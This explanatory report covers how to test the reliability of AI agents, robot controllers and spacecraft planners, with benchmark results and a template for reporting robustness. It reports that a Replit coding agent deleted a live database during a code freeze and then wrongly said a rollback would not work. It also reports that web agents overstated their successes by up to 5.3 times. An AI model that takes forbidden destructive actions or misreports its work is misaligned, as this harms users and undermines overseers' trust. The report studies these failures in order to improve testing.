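Formats can affect results far more than the near-perfect scores suggest. In *One Task, Many Interfaces* (2026), one small model trained with a single extra tool chose correctly 70.8 percent of the time when the right tool came first in the list, and 16.5 percent of the time when a costlier equivalent came first. The model had apparently learned to rely on the order. This is an extreme case from an experiment on training methods, but any test can easily include a reordered tool list.

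### Visible and invisible errors

To test how an agent handles faults, the tester places a program between the agent and its tools. Before each tool call, Gupta's version randomly selects whether a fault occurs and which kind. For a temporary fault, such as a timeout, the agent receives an error message and has to decide whether to retry. For a fault that retrying can't fix, the tool runs normally and the program alters the tool's output, for example by substituting outdated information.

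At the medium setting, 17.5 percent of calls go wrong. Half of these faults are timeouts or temporary rate limits, and the rest are incomplete answers, changed data formats and stale data. Gupta also combines faults with rewordings and calculates pass^k for each combination, since an agent might handle either problem alone but not both together. The design is more useful than the published results, which come from two old models and 20 tasks, with two runs per setting.

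The mix of faults should resemble those that occur in practice. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) bases its mix on incidents from 1,774 software repositories for MCP, a standard way of connecting models to tools. It also varies whether a fault is permanent, temporary or intermittent, because retrying helps only if the fault goes away. A separate benchmark, *SSCBench* (2026), addresses when fault-injection tests count as valid evidence about an agent.

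The most important difference between faults may be whether the agent can see that something has gone wrong, as it can when a timeout produces an error message but not when a tool returns a plausible but wrong price. *AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents on ten cases for each of 12 faults. When a tool failed to run properly, the agents passed 8.6 to 10 of the ten cases on average, depending on the fault. When the tool ran but returned poor data, they passed only 4.2 to 5.2. Ten cases per fault is few, and some of the models were old, but the gap is wide and appeared for all four types of data fault.

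*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with agents that use web pages. It tested eight models from 2025 on 149 tasks across ten purpose-built websites, under seven conditions. The table shows the average share of checkpoints the agents passed.

| Change to the website | Checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Redundant or misleading page code | 50% |
| Clicks and typing fail 35% of the time | 46% |
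| Distorted layout | 46% |
| Pop-up windows | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page explains this | 31% |
| The same, without an explanation | 26% |

In the last condition, a single click only selects an item, and opening it takes a double click. People completed every task in every condition, and the double clicks raised their average only from 7.0 steps to 7.7. The agents' average rose from 62 steps to 91. Each run ended after 100 steps, so some agents may have run out of steps while still making progress.

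The written explanation raised the average by only five points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained ten points, while GLM-4.6V gained almost none. The agents also judged their own results poorly. In the worst case, they reported 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

### Missing, irrelevant and wrong information

Agents also depend on information from people and from earlier work. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered that information in four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the notes from earlier conversations and the tool descriptions. In each place they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or made something incorrect, which gives 12 kinds of change.

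Ten models each attempted 25 tasks from Toolathlon and 25 from APEX-Agents, which covers banking, consulting and corporate law. Each model attempted every task once unchanged and once with each kind of change. APEX-Agents scores include partial credit, while Toolathlon tasks are pass or fail.

| Model | APEX-Agents, unchanged and changed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, unchanged and changed | Relative loss |
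|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5, 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0, 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0, 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0, 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0, 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0, 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0, 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0, 21.4 | 23.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 40.0, 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0, 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Average of all ten | 70.3, 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0, 18.4 | 26.4% |

All ten models did worse on both sets of tasks, which would be very unlikely by chance. The losses of individual models are much less certain. Claude Opus 5 lost 3.7 points on Toolathlon, less than the four points that a single task is worth in the score under unchanged conditions. GPT-5.6-Sol's score of 34.0 under unchanged conditions is not possible with 25 pass-or-fail runs, so something about its scoring must have differed.

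Relative loss can also make a weak agent look good. Kimi-K3 lost the smallest share of its score on APEX-Agents, but it started with the lowest score of the ten models. GPT-5.6-Sol lost more than twice that share and still scored twice as high as Kimi-K3 under changed conditions. Someone choosing an agent should first compare scores under changed conditions, then use the losses to find out which changes cause trouble.

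The three models that rank highest on a general capability index lost, on average, less than half as much as the others. With only ten models, the overall link between capability and robustness was not statistically significant. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 4.4 percent on APEX-Agents and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6 percent, although they differ by only one point on the capability index.

An agent can fail a task when one number is missing from its notes, even if it could look the number up. In one test by Xu and colleagues, the agent had to calculate how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer. The target earned $466 million a year. The buyer paid 4.5 times those earnings, and the market valued the buyer at 17.1 times its own. The correct answer is (17.1 − 4.5) × 466, or about $5,872 million. They removed the 17.1 from the notes but left it in a slide deck that the agent could open. The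 agent looked up only the earnings in the deck, multiplied them by 4.5, and reported the purchase price of $2,097 million as the value added.

To see how common this was, Xu and colleagues read the records of 30 cases in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had succeeded on the unchanged task and failed on the changed one. In 27 of them, the agent never expressed doubt about a value or conclusion. In 13 cases, the first visible error was using a corrupted value.

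The changes may not have caused some of these failures. Twenty of the 30 cases come from Toolathlon, where Lee found that more than a fifth of model-task pairs succeeded on some runs and failed on others even when nothing was changed. The researchers also read only failures, so they can't tell from these records whether agents that express doubt recover more often.

On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request was by far the most harmful change. It also alters the task, because the agent may have to ask a simulated user for necessary information, whereas the original task required no questions. Failing to ask is a real weakness, but it is little evidence of how well the agent's approach to the original task withstands disturbance, so testers should report such cases separately. On APEX-Agents, several kinds of change were about equally harmful, with incorrect procedures slightly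 worse than the others.

Xu and colleagues also examined 67 changes to tool descriptions for one model, Hunyuan-3-High. False descriptions reduced its successes by a net four in 19 runs. Removing a tool reduced them by one in 19, and adding a nonexistent tool reduced them by one in 23. These numbers are tiny, but they fit the pattern that agents cope better with errors they can see.

Success rates also did not reflect an increase in computation. Across all 12 kinds of change, Hunyuan-3-High's successful runs used 73 percent more text on average than its successful runs under unchanged conditions. The median barely changed, so a few very long runs caused most of the increase.

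GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5 are among the newest models in any of these studies, and stronger ones have appeared since. A dispatcher who wants to use a newer model would have to repeat the tests, preferably on real booking requests. The ten models' robustness rankings on APEX-Agents and Toolathlon were almost unrelated, so a good result on legal and financial work would be a poor guide to how a model handles deliveries.

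## How far test results predict reliability in use

A good robustness score shows only how often a particular plan and executor succeeded under the tested deviations. It predicts reliability in use only if the deviations in use resemble the tested ones. Plans can do better in use than in testing, as when the small robots at the T-shaped crossing outperformed their simulations. But the gap between testing and use can be large, and it is unusually well documented for space missions.

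### Two runs on Deep Space One

In May 1999, a NASA program called the Remote Agent took control of the spacecraft Deep Space One. It made plans from broad goals, such as running the ion engine for up to 12 hours, then carried them out and responded to faults. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) reports that the team ran 269 tests of the planner and more than 300 on a simple simulator, repeating them for six releases of the software. Realistic testbeds were scarce and slow, and on one of them the team ran only ten tests in four weeks.

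About 20 hours into the flight experiment, the team noticed that the program had not switched off the engine as planned. Two of its processes were deadlocked, each waiting for the other. The same processes had run together thousands of times on the ground without deadlocking. The team stopped the experiment with about 70 percent of its objectives met and wrote a patch, but the mission declined to send it because it had not been tested enough. Instead, the team designed a new six-hour run and tested it overnight. During that run, a lost message left the program with a wrong estimate of the engine's state, but the error turned out to be harmless.

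The experiment met 100 percent of its objectives, but that figure only measures whether each ability was demonstrated at least once. One of the two runs had to stop early, which is a better measure of reliability.

Havelund, Lowry and colleagues report in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* that the deadlock never appeared in over 300 hours of system testing. That record is still compatible with a rate of one deadlock per 100 hours, which would give a two-day run a 38 percent chance of at least one. That calculation assumes that flight conditions matched the tests, but they also report that the deadlock arose in conditions the testers had not anticipated.

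In 1997, Havelund and colleagues checked a different part of the Remote Agent's code using model checking, which examines every possible order of events in a simplified version of a program. They found five errors, one of which had the same pattern as the later deadlock. Simplifying the code took about 12 working weeks, and the project's formal qualification relied on conventional tests.

### Perseverance

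Earlier Mars rovers followed fixed timetables with a lot of slack. In a study of the Curiosity rover, activities took on average 28 percent less time than allotted. Since October 2023, the Perseverance rover has used an onboard planner that moves activities earlier or later as conditions change.

*In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) describes how engineers tested the Perseverance rover's onboard planner (OBP) against 154 requirements and found 57 anomalies. Each anomaly led to either a software fix or a workaround, such as a new operating rule. Perseverance had been on Mars for over a year by then, so the engineers could also run adapted versions of plans the rover had carried out, which let them test with recorded conditions as well as guesses.

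*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that by December 2025 the planner had handled over 400 plans and 12,000 activities, and the rover had driven more than 20 kilometres under the planner's control. This is good evidence that the planner is usable over a long period, but calculating a failure rate would also require a count of the activities that went wrong.

On 8 and 10 December 2025, NASA's Perseverance rover drove 210 and 246 metres along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude, a vision-language model. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers first ran the commands through a virtual copy of the rover and checked over 500,000 variables. Human drivers then reviewed the routes and, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, made minor changes. One was in a narrow corridor, where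 ground-level pictures that the model had not received showed sand ripples more clearly.

The drives therefore tested a combination of the model, the simulation, the human drivers and the rover's own navigation, which steers around obstacles between waypoints. Two successes in two drives are weak evidence that this combination is reliable, because a combination that failed on half its drives would still complete both one time in four. The two successes are even weaker evidence of how the unreviewed routes would have fared.

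### Robot arms and moved cameras

Vision-language-action models control robots directly from camera images and a written instruction. Many of them score above 90 percent on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tabletop tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of these tasks at a time. The table shows success rates for four of the ten models tested.

| Model | Unchanged | Camera | Lighting | Object layout | Arm's starting pose |
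|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 85.8% | 77.1% | 37.2% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 59.1% | 34.3% | 50.3% |
| π₀ | 94.2% | 15.8% | 79.6% | 70.4% | 6.6% |
| π₀-fast | 85.5% | 66.4% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 24.8% |

The standard score doesn't even predict how the models will rank when the camera changes. Of these four, π₀-fast did worst on the unchanged tasks and best with a changed camera. Some camera changes were large, up to double the original distance, so the figures don't show how a slight knock to the camera would affect performance.

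Changes in wording seemed to do less harm, but this was because the instructions had little effect on what the robot did. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success rate on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm tended to go for the original object. A model that ignores its instructions will pass any test that only rewords them, so testers also need cases where a changed instruction should change what the robot does.

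Fei and colleagues also combined changes in pairs. If two changes have independent effects, and one leaves 60 percent of the original successes while the other leaves 90 percent, together they leave 54 percent. The pairs they tested consistently left fewer successes than independence would imply, so testing one change at a time overestimates reliability when two changes happen together.

Newer models have the same weakness under some conditions. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a model that scores 96.75 percent on LIBERO but 80.03 percent on LIBERO-Plus. The success rate of the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) falls by less than two percentage points when the lighting, background or image noise changes, but is only 9.8 percent when the camera moves.

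*LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 models with changes made during the task, such as moving an object while the robot arm was reaching for it. Success rates fell by an average of 26.5 percentage points. Making the same change before the task started was a poor substitute for this test. One model succeeded 56.7 percent of the time when the target location had moved beforehand, but 29.2 percent when it moved midway.

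All these results compare one simulation with another. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) found that on real robots, lighting mattered least and extra objects on the tabletop mattered most. Lighting also had one of the smaller effects on most of the models in the table, but extra objects barely affected several models in LIBERO-Plus.

### Replit's deleted database

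In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building software with an AI agent from Replit, a coding platform. During a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, the agent deleted the live database. It then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually.

An ordinary test checks whether the finished software works, so it would probably have missed this. A better test would give the agent a copy of a live database, an instruction to change nothing, and a fault that seems easiest to fix by rebuilding the database. The agent would pass only if the database were identical afterwards. A separate test would delete the data and check whether the agent gives correct advice about restoring it.

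Even the right test can miss a rare failure. If an agent deletes the database in one session in 1,000, a hundred test sessions have a 90 percent chance of missing it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development databases from live ones, a remedy that depends less on the agent's behaviour. According to The Stack, he also promised staging environments, where changes can be tried before they go live. An agent without access to the live database can't delete it, however it interprets an instruction. Testers can check the separation directly by trying to get past it.

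### Deviations nobody listed

The Remote Agent's planner tests assumed that the spacecraft would take at most 20 minutes to turn, but some turns took over an hour. The test program also varied conditions only in pairs, but one planning failure depended on three quantities at once. When the project cut its main scenario from six days to two, the slack between activities disappeared and the planner sometimes ran out of time to find a plan.

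After finding these problems, the team identified 25 moments when the shape of a new plan would change and tested 88 starting times at or around them. They found two more bugs without having to test all 172,800 seconds of the two days. The method works only if the testers understand the planner well enough to find those moments.

The general remedy is to have someone other than the designers choose some of the kinds of deviation used in testing, and to hold these back from the designers until the plan is finished. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) in effect did this for robot controllers by changing hardware properties that earlier tests had omitted. One model, Cosmos Policy, fell from 97.3 to 41.9 percent when its control loop ran at a different rate from the one used in training. Held-out deviations give some idea of how a plan copes with surprises, but they include only those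 that somebody thought of.

Proofs have the same limit. In tests of *EvoPlan*, a classical planner solved every household task when the goal and the actions used the same vocabulary, but 44 percent when they used different words, such as "heated" in the goal and "toast" for the action.

### Simulators that share the planner's errors

If the dispatcher's map omits the weight limit on the town bridge, a simulator built from that map will show the van crossing safely every time. The Remote Agent team had a milder version of this problem. It tested for a long time with its own simple simulator, then filed 91 new problem reports in the last four months, while working with the real flight software. Even then, a file of asteroid targets differed between the spacecraft and the ground testbed, so the planner's first problem in flight differed slightly from the one it had solved the day before.

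Test results can be checked against a second simulator, built by other people from other data, or against real trials. Comparisons with real robots suggest how far to trust simulated results. In *SimFoundry* (2026), for example, three models stacked dishes.

| Model | Real success | Simulated success |
|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ | 100% | 64% |
| π₀ | 100% | 34% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 40% | 0% |

One simulator ranked the weakest model last but underestimated the success rates by 36 to 66 percentage points. *RoboLab* (2026) ranked four models in the same order as real trials did, though this would happen by chance one time in 24. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) has stronger evidence, a correlation of 0.96 with results from 752 real picking tasks. The simulator in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) scored models slightly too high.

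Simulators like these can help a tester choose between two plans, but the tester needs real trials to correct the estimated reliability before deciding whether the better plan is good enough. Even an independent simulator can repeat the planner's mistake if the teams that built them relied on the same map or made the same convenient assumption.

### Plans tuned to the test

Fei and colleagues gave a version of OpenVLA-OFT extra training on changes like those in their own test, LIBERO-Plus, and its score on that test rose from 67.9 to 79.5 percent. On the static changes in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the model scored 59.2 percent with the extra training and 59.3 without it. In Cui and colleagues' hardware tests, the extra training raised success with a moved scene camera from 59.0 to 78.7 percent, but made a difference of at most two points for faults that didn't involve that camera.

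So the model learned from the training, but mostly how to handle the changes it had practised. Its higher score on LIBERO-Plus is a poor guide to how it handles anything else. A model can also be tuned to a test without being trained on it. *Is Success All You Need?* (2026) describes a model whose designers tried many combinations of components and kept the one with the best LIBERO-Plus score. The paper counts this as a strength, but it is a reason for caution when using the score to predict reliability. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) warns that even minor differences between a simulator and reality can make it hard to improve real performance by raising a simulated score.

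Staged release offers some protection, because nobody can tune a plan to real events that haven't happened yet. The operator starts with work where failure does little harm and lets the plan control more of the work as results come in. Perseverance's engineers designed the first release of the onboard planner to save energy, and waited until a second release to use the saved energy for extra activities. The Remote Agent had a "safety net" that let the ground team or the spacecraft's own fault protection switch it off with one command.

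Early stages are often too short or too easy to reveal rare failures. The Remote Agent team had intended to begin with a 12-hour run but dropped it when another fault on the spacecraft delayed the schedule. Since the deadlock became apparent only after about 20 hours of the longer run, the 12-hour run might well have finished without problems and increased everyone's confidence.

### A world that drifts

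A test result can go out of date even when the plan stays the same, because cameras get knocked, grippers wear down and calibration shifts. Cui and colleagues tested each hardware fault at five levels of severity and averaged the results over eight models.

| Severity | Success |
|---|---|
| No fault | 93.2% |
| 1 | 91.4% |
| 2 | 84.5% |
| 3 | 76.7% |
| 4 | 59.1% |
| 5 | 50.9% |

At the lowest fault level, a two-degree twist in the scene camera did little harm, but success fell quickly as the faults grew. Software agents drift in other ways, for example when a supplier updates the language model or a tool's date format changes.

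The remedy is to retest at intervals and after every known change. Perseverance's engineers repeated a large share of their test procedures when a new version of the flight software arrived. Retesting finds a decline only after it has begun, and small declines take many runs to detect. A tester needs about 430 runs before a change and 430 after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the success rate from 95 to 90 percent. Recording the outcome of every real job takes less work and covers the conditions of actual use.

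### What a robustness report should state

*LIBERO-MOR* (2026) recommends reporting which conditions cause failure and how their effect changes with severity, alongside the ordinary success rate. Someone deciding whether to rely on a plan needs a few more facts. A report on the dispatcher's booking agent might look like this.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| What ran | Model version and tools; may make bookings but not delete them; nobody checks the result |
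| Deviations | Tool timeouts; wrong addresses in the agent's notes |
| Their source | Last year's requests; the length of timeouts is a guess |
| Left out | Two agents booking at once; deliberate attacks |
| Results | Timeouts, 238 successes in 240 runs; wrong addresses, 171 in 240 |
| Held out | The designers had not seen the wrong-address cases |
| Setting | A copy of the booking system, not the live one |
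| Worst outcome | Vaccine sent to a closed clinic |
| Valid until | The model or a tool changes, or three months pass |

The two results average 85 percent, but that average doesn't predict reliability in use, because the tester chose to run equal numbers of each kind of test. To estimate failures in use, the dispatcher multiplies each deviation's failure rate by how often it occurs and, if deviations rarely coincide, adds the products. If one request in 50 involves a wrong address and about 30 percent of those requests fail, wrong addresses cause about 0.6 percent of all bookings to fail.

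### Setting a pass mark

The pass mark should follow from what a failure costs. Suppose the agent saves *s* on each job compared with a clerk, a failure costs *L*, and the clerk fails at rate *q*₀. The agent is worth using if its own failure rate *q* satisfies

*q* < *q*₀ + *s*/*L*.

If using an agent instead of a clerk saves a dispatcher £4 per booking, each failed booking costs £200 and the clerk gets 0.5 percent of bookings wrong, the agent can fail on up to 2.5 percent of bookings before it loses the dispatcher money. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the agent's failure rate is within this limit takes about 118 test runs without a failure, with each type of booking as common as it is expected to be in use. If earlier agents failed twice as often in use as in testing, the dispatcher should halve the limit to 1.25 percent, which takes about 238 runs without a failure.

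This calculation treats all failures as equally costly. Suppose the agent could also delete the whole delivery schedule, at a cost of £50,000. One such accident in 12,500 bookings would cancel the saving, and ruling out that rate takes about 37,000 runs without an accident. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and does catastrophic harm in the rest would still have a good average. They cite American aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which would take about three billion hours without such an error to demonstrate by testing alone.

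For failures this costly, reducing *L* is usually easier than measuring *q*. If a tested backup cuts the cost of a wiped schedule from £50,000 to £500, the agent breaks even when it wipes the schedule once in 125 bookings, and about 370 clean runs are enough to rule out a rate that high. Removing the agent's permission to delete would be better still.
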